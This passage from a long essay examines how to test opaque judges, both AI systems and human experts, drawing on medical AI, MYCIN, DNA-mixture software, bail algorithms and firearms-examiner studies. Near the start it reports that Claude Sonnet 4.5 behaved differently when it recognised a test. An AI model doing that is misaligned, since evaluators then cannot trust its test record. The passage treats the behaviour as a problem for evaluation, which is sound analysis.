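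How much this weakens the modest claim depends on the system. A retinal program can only answer "refer" or "do not refer", so testers can find out how often it gives each answer wrongly if they vary the photographs enough. A system that writes and runs its own programs can do far more things than anyone could test. It may also behave differently when it recognises a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in Anthropic's experiments. A good record may therefore not prove that such a system is accurate, and looking inside it may be the only way to find out whether the record is misleading. This does not refute the modest claim, which is about systems with proven accuracy, but the claim may not yet apply to the most capable systems.

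### How people use what they cannot interpret

In most hospitals, an algorithm advises a doctor, who may ignore it. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard argue in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (2023) that a more accurate algorithm can therefore lead to worse care. Studies of algorithm aversion have found that people, particularly experts, reject an algorithm's advice after seeing it make even small mistakes or when they find it opaque.

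Some invented figures show how this could happen. Suppose doctors working alone are right in 80% of cases. An opaque program is right in 95%, but the doctors follow it only 60% of the time. A simpler program is right in 92%, and because they understand it they follow it 90% of the time. If their decision to follow the advice has nothing to do with whether it is correct, the results are

opaque program: 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 80% = 89%

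simpler program: 0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 80% = 90.8%.

Doctors make more correct decisions with the less accurate program. This refutes the strong claim, at least if "accuracy" means the accuracy of the program alone. It doesn't count against London's position, since he asked for trials that measure patient outcomes, and such a trial would favour the simpler program. If the doctors came to trust the opaque program and followed it 90% of the time, the share of correct decisions made with it would rise to 93.5%, and the simpler program would lose its advantage.

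Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard also report that doctors do not always want the most accurate tool. In one set of interviews, some pathologists wanted a program only to point out suspicious areas, which they would then judge for themselves. An explanation of why an area looked suspicious might help them more than a few extra points of accuracy. Tests can settle this too, by measuring how well the pathologists do with each tool.

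One way to make a black box easier to use is to add a post-hoc explanation, an account of a decision produced after it was made. A common method is to alter the input slightly many times, watch how the output changes, and fit a simple model to the results. For images, a saliency map colours the areas that seem to have influenced the answer most. Boris Babic and colleagues criticised such methods in *Science* in 2021. In a passage quoted by Mayo (2022) in *The AI/ML Wars*, they call the benefit "fool's gold" because the explanation may have nothing to do with the real reasons for the output. They want regulators to rely on clinical trials of how a system performs when its intended users operate it. Some evidence supports their distrust. Julius Adebayo and colleagues found that saliency maps for a trained network were often much the same as those for a network with random weights, which had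 learned nothing.

Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, reply that an explanation can be useful without being a true account of how the system works. They cite an experiment in which radiologists looked for lung lesions with the help of an AI system. Those who also saw saliency maps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only the system's answers. They were more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. The paper also cites studies in which explanations made people perform worse or trust the system too much, so the benefit depends on the task and the method.

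Babic's group and their critics both judge an explanation by whether it helps people make better decisions, which can be tested. If explanations help with one hospital task, the hospital should provide them for that task. But this does not justify requiring them for every system, including those whose users do as well or better without them.

Cinà and colleagues object to treating testing and explanation as alternatives, since a hospital can have both. Trials are slow and expensive, and an explanation might reveal that a model is medically implausible before anyone pays for a trial. Inspection can also reveal a fault that an accuracy score does not show, as when researchers noticed that a model treated asthma as lowering the risk of death from pneumonia. Cinà and colleagues also argue that clinical testing alone cannot prevent a loss of human control, because algorithms spread quickly and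 can become unreliable when their inputs change. Doctors could notice this unreliability through explanations or by checking the algorithm's answers against later diagnoses, although such checks may take months and some patients never return. Cinà and colleagues accept that a program that only speeds up image processing may not need an explanation, so their disagreement with the modest claim is about particular uses.

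The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin questions whether anyone has to choose between accuracy and understanding. In 2019 she argued that simple models can often match black boxes, particularly on data such as age and blood pressure, where each variable has a clear meaning. Such a model might be a short list of rules or a points score that a doctor can add up by hand. Cinà and colleagues cite a stroke-prediction model that is as easy to read as the scores doctors already use and as accurate as the best machine-learning methods. Rudin proposed that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well.

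Interpretable models are harder to build for images, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Grote doubts that very simple models will be good enough for medical images, but sees more promise in neural networks with some understandable parts, such as one that reads mammograms by a method modelled on how radiologists compare cases. Mayo adds that an interpretable model needs testing as much as any other. She cites a model used at Duke University to choose chemotherapy for breast cancer patients. It was not a black box in the usual sense, but doctors used it before anyone had properly validated it, and it later proved badly flawed.

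Rudin's rule requires a change to the modest claim. It would forbid a black box with proven accuracy only because people can understand an equally accurate alternative. That seems reasonable, since doctors can then check the answer without any loss of accuracy for patients. A better version of the claim is that nobody should require explainability if that would reduce accuracy. London's aspirin example is compatible with this version, because nobody would have refused an equally good painkiller that doctors understood.

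### Reasons owed to the person affected

Another objection is that a prisoner refused parole is owed reasons, however accurate the algorithm is and whether or not explanations help people get the right answer. Suppose the algorithm is right about 90% of the prisoners it classifies as dangerous. The prisoner may be among the other 10%, but cannot show this without knowing what the decision was based on.

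Several philosophers who are relaxed about black boxes accept something like this. Zerilli and colleagues point out that nobody can appeal against a decision without knowing its grounds. A non-binding passage in European data protection law similarly says that people should be able to obtain an explanation of certain automated decisions. London thinks that in medicine, restricting algorithms to their tested uses can provide much of the protection people need against arbitrary treatment. This protects patients as a group, but a similar restriction would not give an individual prisoner any stated grounds to dispute.

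In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) reply to Durán and Jongsma by distinguishing epistemic justification (what to believe) from normative justification (what to do). A parole board might have good grounds to believe a prediction and still lack the right to keep someone in prison because of it. The public may also distinguish between kinds of decision. In a study with two citizens' juries, members were less inclined to favour explanations over accuracy in health care than in other settings.

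It is less clear what kind of reasons people are owed. A list of a million weights would not help the prisoner. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue that fairness and the ability to contest a decision depend on understanding why the decision is correct, which they distinguish from transparency about the algorithm. A loan applicant, for instance, could check and dispute the statement that her income would not cover the repayments, even if she knew nothing about the algorithm.

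But a good justification may have played no part in the decision. Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring imagine a manager who rejects a proposal for lack of money, when his real reason is that it would threaten his own position. Lack of money may be a good reason to reject it, but finding the money would not change his mind. The loan applicant has the same problem if she earns more and the bank refuses her again. She needs a good reason that also actually led to the decision. With an algorithm, the bank can at least partly check this by raising the income in her application and running it again. It can't repeat the decision this way with a loan officer, who will remember the first application.

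This objection defeats the modest claim for decisions such as parole, where the person affected has a right to contest the result. It applies to people as well as machines, since even a judge with an outstanding record has to give reasons for a sentence. It has less force for eye screening, because an examination at the eye clinic can correct a mistaken referral without the patient having to contest the program's result.

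## Stating the claim and finding the right answers

A statement such as "this program is 90% accurate" is too vague to test. Testers need to know what the program judges, in which cases, for what decision, and compared with whom. A testable claim might be that a program detects diabetic eye disease in adults photographed with a particular camera, and misses no more disease than current graders do, when a clinic uses it to decide whom to refer. A test of this claim would not show how well the program works for children or for choosing treatments.

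Nine countries and the European Union advise testers to define in advance what they are measuring and to state what the definition leaves out (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2026). People who rely on human experts usually accept much broader claims of competence. For example, a licensed radiologist may read many kinds of scan without having taken an accuracy test on most of them.

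### A correct prediction and the wrong decision

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. One model produced rules that people could read, including a rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk. Asthmatics in the data did die less often, because they tended to seek help sooner and because doctors regarded them as high-risk, treated them aggressively and often sent them to intensive care.

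Neural networks predicted deaths more accurately than the other models, but the researchers thought them too risky for real patients and used a simpler method. Caruana (2017), a computer scientist who worked on the project, thinks the networks had probably learned the same thing about asthma, so a hospital that used one to decide whom to admit could have harmed asthmatics. The researchers found the problem because they could read the rules. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that a newer readable model showed similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease, which nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Caruana worries that a network may contain other harmful patterns that nobody knows to look for.

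London thinks the model was wrong only if its users misunderstood what it predicted. Given the care patients were receiving, asthmatics were less likely to die, and a hospital could use the model to find patients who needed more care than they were getting. The hospital could not use the model to predict who would die without that care. This was a problem for every patient in the data, since treatment had affected all their outcomes.

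An accuracy test would miss the problem. Suppose 5% of asthmatics die with intensive care, but 25% would die with ordinary care. A model that gives asthmatics a 5% risk will do well when tested against the hospital's records, because every asthmatic in them had intensive care. If the hospital then moves asthmatics to ordinary care because of this low predicted risk, five times as many will die.

London's restriction would have protected the patients with heart disease as well as the asthmatics, even if nobody had known about either pattern. But hospitals often want to know a patient's risk to decide whether to admit them, so a warning about the model's proper use might not stop hospitals from using it for that decision. A doctor who had seen few asthmatics die of pneumonia could make the same mistake, but one working on the ward would probably know that the asthmatics had been in intensive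 care.

### The range of cases a test supports

Software that analyses mixed DNA shows why a claim has to state the range of cases. A swab from a door handle may contain DNA from several people. A laboratory's instruments show the genetic variants in the swab as peaks, which are higher for people who left more DNA. Peaks from different people overlap, the copying process adds small false peaks, and a person who left very little DNA may have variants that don't show up at all. Programs deal with this by calculating a likelihood ratio:

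likelihood ratio = probability of these peaks if the suspect contributed ÷ probability of these peaks if the suspect did not.

PCAST concluded in 2017 that published tests supported this kind of software for mixtures of three people in which the person of interest had left at least 20% of the DNA. There was little evidence for mixtures of more people or for smaller shares. The few studies of four or five contributors often made all their mixtures from a few groups of people, sometimes only one, although the difficulty of interpreting a mixture depends on how much the contributors' genetic variants overlap. In 2018, Jo-Anne Bright and colleagues responded with results from 31 laboratories on 2,825 mixtures of three to six people, which widened the tested range for one program, STRmix.

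STRmix and a rival program, TrueAllele, had given conflicting results in a murder case in upstate New York about whether the defendant had contributed about 1% of the DNA in a sample. The judge refused to admit evidence from the software because nobody had tested it enough, and the defendant was later acquitted. PCAST then met the developers of both programs. John Buckleton, of STRmix, agreed that developers needed to test such software on different kinds of mixture. Mark Perlin, of TrueAllele, said that testing was unnecessary because his program's likelihood-ratio method could not, mathematically, implicate the wrong person.

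The mathematics guarantees less than Perlin claimed. If all the probabilities in the calculation are correct, the average likelihood ratio for people who did not contribute is 1, so at most one in 1,000 of them can get a ratio of 1,000 or more. False implication is then rare but still possible. The guarantee fails if the probabilities are wrong, and they depend on assumptions about how often false peaks appear and real ones go missing. PCAST rejected Perlin's argument because only tests can show whether those assumptions are right. The two programs' disagreement supports PCAST, since both calculated likelihood ratios.

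Some forensic examiners similarly defend their ability to tell fingerprints or shoes apart by saying that no two are identical. PCAST replied that no amount of research on uniqueness can show how often an examiner gets the right answer. So people and programs both need testing across the range of cases they will handle. Programs are easier to test because a laboratory can run the same version on thousands of DNA mixtures, which an examiner would need months to interpret.

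### Choosing the comparator

How good a judge looks depends on the comparator, the human or existing practice that testers compare it with. MYCIN, an early medical program, shows how much difference this makes. Stanford researchers developed it in the 1970s to recommend antibiotics, using knowledge collected from specialists. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared its prescriptions for ten patients with meningitis to those of Stanford doctors and a medical student, and to the treatment the patients had received. Eight specialists from other institutions judged whether each prescription was acceptable, and they accepted 65% of MYCIN's.

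| Comparator | Share rated acceptable | MYCIN's lead in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Best of five Stanford specialists | 62.5% | 2.5 |
| Median of the five specialists | 57.5% | 7.5 |
| Treatment the patients actually received | 57.5% | 7.5 |
| Resident (a doctor in training) | 45% | 20 |
| Medical student | 30% | 35 |

MYCIN led the best specialist by two ratings out of 80, too few to show that it was better. It led the student by a large margin, but hospitals were not proposing to rely on students to treat meningitis.

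Present practice is usually the right comparator for a hospital deciding whether to adopt a program, because it is what patients will get otherwise. It includes the effects of tiredness and staff shortages, which a test of rested specialists would miss. The median practitioner is more useful for judging whether a program has reached ordinary professional competence. (Regulators make this choice in different ways.)

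A panel is harder to beat than its average member. If three graders are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, their majority vote is right 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of the time. A program that is right 85% of the time would therefore be more accurate than each grader but less accurate than their majority vote. Real graders tend to find the same cases difficult, so the benefit of a panel is usually smaller.

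Beating the best expert is the most impressive result, but the best expert is hard to identify from a few attempts. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose research experiments, has at least two experts try each task and uses the best attempt as its expert baseline. Taking the better of two attempts raises the baseline even if the experts are equally good, because one will usually be luckier. If scores follow a bell curve, the increase averages about 0.56 standard deviations, and it grows with every expert added. Anyone using such a baseline needs to report how many experts tried each task and whether the AI system was also scored on its best attempt.

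Many AI evaluations include no human comparison. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of tests for language models, found a human baseline in 146 papers and none in 305. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined reports on 101 tests, mostly of models that interpret images. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those said how long people had to answer. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) argued that flaws in language tests had favoured programs or made comparisons with people unfair. It concluded that there were no good grounds for calling the language models of the time superhuman, or for saying that humans were still better.

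*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for tests of whether AI systems could help people make chemical or biological weapons. Under the standard, developers who use a human baseline should report how many people took the test, their qualifications, how they were recruited and how uncertain their scores are. Developers should also disclose differences between the human and AI tests, such as giving people only the questions in their own field. If there is no human baseline, they should explain why and offer another comparison. McCaslin and colleagues think experts will often be the most informative comparison group for these tests, but warn that "expert" can mean many things. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science adds that baselines should be validated and statistically robust.

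Institutions rarely ask whether a new human expert is better than the existing ones. A grader can meet the English eye-screening service's minimum standards and still be worse than most colleagues. But if the service replaced good graders with a program that only just met those standards, patients would be worse off, so the service also needs to compare a program with current practice.

### Sources of ground truth

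The most certain answers come from cases that testers make themselves, because those answers don't depend on anyone's opinion. A laboratory can mix the DNA of three volunteers in known proportions, or collect prints from known fingers, and then give the same samples to examiners and programs. But these samples may be easier to judge than real evidence, and for many tasks, such as detecting cancer in patients, testers can't create the cases they need.

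Later events are the next best source of right answers for checking predictions. Whether a patient died within a month also doesn't depend on the judge's opinion. However, one death does not show that a forecast of a 10% risk was wrong, so testers need many cases. The decision made after a prediction can also change the outcome. A doctor or program that correctly warns that a patient will die without surgery may look wrong when surgery saves the patient.

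For a judgement about the present, such as whether a lump is cancer, a better measurement is often more useful than waiting. Doctors can check a scan with a biopsy, and forensic scientists can check a microscopic hair comparison with DNA analysis. PCAST cites a 2002 FBI study in which DNA analysis showed that 11% of the hair samples examiners had found indistinguishable came from different people. Checking whether the examiners agreed with each other could not have revealed this. Better measurements are sometimes wrong too, and hospitals tend to order them only for patients who already look ill.

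Expert consensus is the weakest source, because the experts who provide the answers may make the same mistakes as the judge. Testers often use it because nothing better is available.

### Why consensus cannot show that a judge beats the experts

Suppose a panel's majority answer is right for 90 of 100 photographs. If testers treat the panel's answers as the ground truth, a program that is right about all 100 scores 90%, while a program that copies the panel, including its ten mistakes, scores 100%. A human grader who correctly disagrees with the panel also loses points. Programs can benefit from this scoring more easily than people can, because a network trained on a panel's labels may learn the panel's mistakes.

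Yu and colleagues also took care to avoid prejudice against computers in the MYCIN evaluation. They put the prescriptions in a standard format and a random order. The eight specialists who rated them did not know who had written each one, or that a program had written any. Their ratings are therefore good evidence of how acceptable specialists found MYCIN's prescriptions compared with those of the Stanford doctors. But the ratings cannot show that MYCIN was better than the eight specialists, because MYCIN lost points whenever they disagreed with it.

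In one case, MYCIN prescribed penicillin, as did four of the eight specialists. The other four prescribed penicillin with a second drug and rated penicillin alone unacceptable. In another case, most of the specialists agreed with MYCIN that the patient needed drugs for tuberculosis, but two rated this unacceptable. MYCIN's score depended partly on which specialists the researchers had happened to invite.

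Yu and colleagues also checked whether each prescription would have worked against the infection that doctors eventually identified, a standard that did not depend on the specialists' opinions. MYCIN passed in all ten cases, as did three of the five Stanford specialists and the doctors who had treated the patients. One of these three specialists had the lowest acceptability rating of the five, while the specialist with the highest rating failed in one case. This standard is incomplete, because a doctor can pass by prescribing several powerful drugs to everyone. The doctors who treated the patients had prescribed two or three drugs in eight of the cases, and one drug or none would have been enough in six of those.

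Disagreement between experts remains a problem for newer systems. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) describes an AI audit that flagged possible problems in 124 urology consultations. Three academic urologists used the same guidelines and transcripts to judge which flags were meaningful, but their agreement was only slight to fair. The system's measured accuracy therefore depended on which urologist provided the answers. Experts can settle some disagreements through discussion, such as whether a medical note includes an instruction about emergencies. Other questions, such as whether the note is complete enough, may have no single right answer for either a human auditor or a program.

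Under certain assumptions, though, imperfect human labels can show that a program beats the average expert. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, first use the experts' disagreements to set a limit on their accuracy. If two experts are each right with probability a, and one being right makes the other no less likely to be right, then both are right at least a² of the time. They agree whenever both are right, so

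a² ≤ rate of agreement, and therefore a ≤ √(rate of agreement).

If experts agree with one another 64% of the time, their average accuracy is at most about 80%. (The formula is for a large group of experts with differing accuracies, but the reasoning is the same.)

Xu and colleagues then set a minimum for the program's accuracy. They assume that when the majority of experts is wrong, the program is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. Under this assumption, the program is right at least as often as it agrees with the majority. A program that agrees with the majority 85% of the time is right at least 85% of the time, so it beats experts whose average accuracy is at most 80%.

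The second assumption is doubtful for a program that learned from the same experts. If it has learned their shared mistakes, it will often be wrong when the majority is wrong, and agreeing with the experts will make it look more accurate than it is. The method also compares the program only with the average expert, so it cannot show that the program is more accurate than the panel as a whole.

Experts can recognise a better answer than their own if checking is easier than solving. Saralajew, Shaker and colleagues (2022), in *A Human-Centric Assessment Framework for AI*, propose a test in which a lead expert accepts or rejects solutions without knowing whether a person or a program produced them, or even that a program is involved. The program's performance counts as superhuman if the lead expert accepts far more of its solutions than of the human's. The lead expert does not have to be able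 to solve the problems. For instance, laboratory experiments can check a program's prediction of a protein's shape even if no biologist could have predicted it. But the specialists who rated MYCIN could judge it only by their own opinion of what the patient needed.

### Outcomes that nobody gets to see

Even when the ground truth comes from later events, it may be missing for some cases. For example, a bail judge in the United States decides whether to release a defendant before trial. The court can find out whether the defendant would return for the hearing only if the judge releases them. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, because the decision determines which outcomes they can observe.

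Suppose a judge releases 60 of 100 defendants, and 12 of them miss their hearings. An algorithm would also have released 60, though not all the same people.

| | Judge released | Judge jailed |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm would release | 45 defendants, of whom 6 missed court | 15 defendants, outcomes unknown |
| Algorithm would jail | 15 defendants, of whom 6 missed court | 25 defendants, outcomes unknown |

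The judge's failure rate is 12 in 60, or 20%. The algorithm's is between 6 in 60 and 21 in 60, depending on how many of the 15 defendants in the top right cell would have missed court. The algorithm does better than the judge if fewer than six of them would have. If they are like the 45 whom both would release, about two would miss court, and the algorithm's failure rate would be much lower than the judge's. But the judge may have jailed them because of something in the courtroom that the algorithm's data did not include.

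In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues reduced this problem using records of more than 750,000 defendants in New York City. Some judges there release many more defendants than others, and which judge a defendant gets is largely a matter of chance. Suppose a lenient judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and a stricter judge releases 60 of another 100 much like them. The researchers know what happened to all 80 whom the lenient judge released. They use the algorithm to pick the 20 with the highest predicted risk, treat those 20 as jailed, and compare the remaining 60 with the 60 whom the stricter judge released. This comparison doesn't require knowing what jailed defendants would have done if released.

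The algorithm chose better than the stricter judges. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that it could reduce failures to appear by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing failures to appear. These larger estimates are less certain than the comparison between judges because they require assumptions about how jailed defendants would have behaved. The comparison provides no evidence about defendants whom even lenient judges jail. It also assumes that lenient and strict judges are about equally good at using what they see in court.

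Selective labels affect tests of people as well. If a judge jails someone who would have returned to court, the judge never finds out about the mistake, so a very strict judge can have an excellent record among the people released. Doctors who order biopsies only for suspicious scans have the same gap in their records. But comparing a doctor with a new program can be unfair to the program, because the doctor's decisions determined which outcomes the testers can see.

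### Outcomes that stand in for something else

Bail judges may care about more than whether a defendant returns to court. They may jail someone because they fear violence, and a test that counts only missed hearings would treat this as a mistake. Kleinberg and colleagues checked other outcomes, including violent crime, and found that the algorithm could improve those too. The same problem arises whenever testers measure something easier to record than what they want to know.

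Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues described a serious example in *Science* in 2019. American hospitals were using a commercial algorithm to choose patients for a programme of extra care. The hospitals wanted to find patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost. It predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. But less was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients.

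Testing the algorithm against actual costs would have revealed little wrong, because it predicted them well. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing its scores with measures of health. Choosing patients by health need would have raised the share of automatically qualifying patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. When the researchers worked with the developer to predict a combination of health and cost instead, the bias fell by 84%.

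A nurse choosing patients for the same programme might also confuse expensive patients with sick ones, and a hospital that checked the nurse's choices against costs would miss the mistake too. The mistake may be easier to find in an algorithm because its developers have to specify exactly what it predicts. A nurse may have no single target, or may have one but be unable to describe it.

### Mistakes in the answer key

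An answer key can be wrong even in a subject where every question has a definite answer. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems 50 unpublished research problems collected from theoretical physicists. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to have got several wrong, but checking with the physicists revealed subtle errors in their own solutions. Once these were corrected, Astra's answers to those problems turned out to be right. With internet access, it solved 49 of the 50.

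The physicists could correct the key because they could redo the calculations. If they had voted on the answers and treated the vote as final, Astra would have lost marks for being right. The wording of two other problems left some conventions open, so more than one answer was reasonable. Chandra and colleagues changed the key to accept the alternatives that the systems had used.

People taking an exam with a faulty key would have the same difficulty, and they too should be able to challenge the key. But checking only the answers marked wrong can make any person or program look more accurate than it is, because a wrong answer that matches a mistake in the key is marked right and nobody has a reason to look at it again. To find these mistakes, testers also need to check a sample of the answers marked right.

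Chandra and colleagues chose problems with definite answers so that they could score the systems' responses automatically. They note that physicists also have to decide which questions are worth asking, and that the systems still seemed poor at this, although the researchers had not measured it. Astra's score therefore supports a claim about difficult calculations. Testing whether it can choose a good research question would require another source of right answers.

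## Designing a test that resembles ordinary work

A tester with a precise claim and a reliable answer key still has to choose the cases, find people to judge them, decide what to tell the judges, and handle the questions they leave blank. Each of these choices can raise or lower a score even if the judges' ability stays the same. Statisticians have criticised tests of firearms examiners, for example, on all four points.

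A gun leaves fine marks on the bullets it fires and on the cartridge cases it ejects. An examiner compares two sets of marks under a microscope and reports an identification (the same gun made them), an elimination (different guns made them) or an inconclusive result.

### How testers choose the cases

Suppose a tester sends an examiner sample bullets from guns A, B and C, and a questioned bullet that one of them fired. This is a closed set, because the right gun is always among the options. An examiner who can rule out A and B can answer "C" even if the questioned bullet agrees little with the samples from C. In an open set, the questioned bullet may have come from a gun D that the tester didn't sample. The examiner then has to decide whether the agreement with C is good enough for an identification. Examiners face the same decision in criminal cases, because the police may have seized the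 wrong gun.

If gun D leaves marks much like those of gun C, an examiner might wrongly identify C. A closed-set study can't measure how often this happens. PCAST concluded in 2017 that closed-set studies of firearms examiners had understated the rates of false positives and inconclusive answers more than a hundredfold. The studies being compared used different examiners and guns, so the design may not explain all of the difference, but it probably explains most of it.

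A committee on firearms evidence defended tests in which examiners sort a whole set of bullets, because real examinations often begin by sorting the ammunition from a crime scene. PCAST replied that examiners testify in court that a particular gun fired a particular bullet, so a test has to measure how often they get that right. Stephen Bunch, who had co-written a study of this kind that tested eight FBI examiners, agreed that the answers within a set depend on one another. He tried to correct for this by estimating how many independent comparisons the study contained. On his estimate, the study could not rule out a false positive rate as high as 4.3%.

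Many tests of AI models are closed sets too. A model can answer a multiple-choice question by ruling out the wrong options, but a doctor who asks it the same question has no list of options. Testers can open the set by sometimes leaving out the right answer and adding "none of these".

The test cases also have to cover the range that the judge will meet at work. In *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons*, Cuellar, Vanderplas and colleagues (2024) reviewed 28 studies and found no evidence that any of them used a representative selection of guns and ammunition. None reported using damaged or corroded guns. Results can differ a lot even between guns of the same model. In a large study by the FBI and the Ames Laboratory, a US government research centre, examiners compared cartridge cases from 27 Beretta pistols of one model. When the two cartridge cases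 came from different guns, eliminations made up between 26% and 86% of answers, depending on the pistol.

The number of guns in a test matters as much as the number of answers. The FBI and Ames study reported a false positive rate of 0.93% for cartridge cases, with an uncertainty range of 0.55% to 1.57%. Cuellar and colleagues calculate that the top of that range would rise to at least 18% if it allowed for differences between the 37 guns in the study. Those guns can form only 18 pairs with no gun in common. If 18% of all pairs of guns were similar enough to mislead every examiner, a random selection of 18 pairs would still have about a 3% chance (0.82¹⁸) of including none of them, however many examiners judged each pair. This is a worst case, since some mistakes come from the examiners rather than the guns. The same reasoning applies to programs. Testing a program on a million retinal photographs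 from only three cameras gives little evidence of how it would perform with other cameras.

### Who takes part and what they are told

Khan and Carriquiry (2023) report in *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* that every forensic black-box study they know of relied on volunteers, usually recruited through the email lists of professional organisations. Volunteers may be more confident or more skilled than their colleagues.

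Entry rules can narrow the group further. The FBI and Ames study accepted only practising American examiners who belonged to the examiners' professional association and worked in accredited public laboratories. Courts do not require any of this of an expert witness. Khan and Carriquiry looked up the CVs of 60 firearms experts in a legal database and found that only 38% were both current members of the association and public employees. (The database contains too many federal cases to be representative, so this is a rough figure.)

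In *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (2023), which reports the study's results, Monson, Smith and Peters accept that they had a sample of convenience, but reply that there is no empirical basis for assuming that volunteers perform better. Neither side can settle this without results from people who did not volunteer. The entry rules are a problem in any case, because a test that leaves out unaccredited laboratories can't show how often their examiners are wrong. In a study of palm prints by Heidi Eldridge and colleagues, people employed outside the United States were 18% of the active participants and made half of the false positives. If the researchers had admitted only Americans, as the FBI and Ames study did, they would have reported a lower error rate.

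People testing a program don't need volunteers, since one copy can represent all the others. However, a company can refuse to take part in a comparison, or enter only the version that did best in its own trials.

Participants also need to know what the permitted answers mean. Some laboratories do not let examiners declare an elimination from fine marks alone, so their examiners must answer "inconclusive" where others would answer "elimination". A test that pools their answers mixes up differences in skill with differences in rules. The wording of the instructions can cause a similar problem with a language model, but a tester can rerun the whole test with different wording and measure how much the score changes.

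Examiners in a study usually know less about the case than they would at work, where they may hear about other evidence against the suspect. This information can bias them, so a test without it may make them look more accurate than they are at work. Examiners also know they are in a study. Monson, Smith and Peters had to tell them, because American law protects people who take part in research.

### Unfinished tests

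Khan and Carriquiry estimate that at least 32% of the people who signed up for the FBI and Ames study returned no answers, and that the rest left about 35% of their comparisons unanswered. Other forensic studies have similar gaps.

| Study | Enrolled but answered nothing | Comparisons left unanswered by those who took part |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints, 2011 | 33.5% | 0.2% |
| Cartridge cases, 2014 | 23.2% | 0.06% |
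| Shoeprints, 2020 | 33.0% | 9.6% |
| Palm prints, 2021 | 31.1% | 27.5% |

Missing answers do little harm if they are random. But if people skip the comparisons they would have got wrong, the error rate among the remaining answers will be too low. Researchers have often said that examiners were too busy to finish, but Khan and Carriquiry point out that a busy examiner may skip the hardest comparisons because they take the longest.

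They looked for a pattern in the palm-print data, where 49 of 197 examiners had left more than half of their comparisons blank. Examiners employed outside the United States, who had made more than their share of errors, were 19% of all examiners but 29% of those 49. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about 5% of the time. Examiners from unaccredited laboratories were also more likely to leave most of the test blank, but two other groups with higher error rates were not. This evidence is weak, especially because checking four groups makes a chance pattern more likely.

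Khan and Carriquiry then simulated a test similar to the FBI and Ames study to see how much missing answers could affect the error rate. In one version, examiners left blank 87% of the comparisons they would have got wrong. The false positive rate was 0.7% among the answers they gave, the same as the real study had reported for bullets, but 3.6% across all comparisons. The simulation shows that missing answers could hide errors, but not that they did so in the real study. In data that the study's researchers later released, every false positive came from an examiner who had left nothing blank, which does not fit the simulation.

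Programs also leave some cases unanswered. A program that screens retinal photographs may reject a blurred one, and an AI agent may run out of time before it finishes a task. If testers drop these cases, the program will look more useful than it is, because in ordinary work somebody still has to examine the patient or finish the task. Testers should publish the full list of assigned cases, including those the person or program didn't answer.

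### What flawed studies can still contribute

Cuellar and colleagues concluded that all 28 firearms studies were invalid, meaning they could not establish whether firearms examination works. None had calculated in advance how many guns and examiners it needed, shown that its cases and participants were representative, or correctly calculated its margins of uncertainty. Nearly all also mishandled missing answers and either ignored inconclusive answers or counted them as correct. Combining the results would not help, because the studies share these flaws.

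This means the error rates are unknown, not that they are high. One of the paper's four authors, Michael Rosenblum, has been an expert witness for the defence in a firearms case, and the paper reuses some of what he wrote for that case. This is a reason to check the argument carefully, but most of the argument relies on standards that American regulators already apply to medical tests, including tests that depend on human judgement.

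In *Towards cumulative forensic science*, Chin, Growns and colleagues (2026) agree that firearms research as a whole has not avoided these flaws, but they argue that a study with any one of them can still add to what is known. For example, a study that tests volunteers on hundreds of guns and another that tests randomly chosen examiners on only ten would each supply something the other lacked. Combining studies this way works only if their flaws differ, so the argument is more useful for planning new firearms research than for defending the existing studies.

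A flawed study can also refute a strong claim. If firearms examiners who volunteer for a study and know they are in it sometimes make false identifications, then examiners are not infallible, even if nobody can say how often they are wrong.

### Houston's blind tests

A blind test avoids some of these problems because the person being tested does not know the case is a test. The Houston Forensic Science Center, which does forensic work for the city's police, has mixed blind tests into its casework since 2015. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the program works. Staff in a separate quality division invent a case, with a false name, a Houston address and a police case number. They prepare much of the evidence themselves, such as a crowbar with fingerprints on it, but managers in the firearms section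 make the fired bullets and cartridge cases. The laboratory then submits the evidence through the police property room. Several police officers let the quality staff send requests in the officers' names.

Analysts know that the programme exists but not which cases are tests. An analyst who spots a test gets a Starbucks gift card, and one who mistakes a real case for a test pays a dollar. By the end of 2018, analysts had completed 901 tests and spotted 51 of them, including 3 of the 25 firearms tests. Some forms had handwriting too neat for a police officer, so the quality staff began to write more messily, sometimes with the wrong hand. One examiner recognised a gun from the laboratory's own collection, and another thought the fired evidence looked "too clean".

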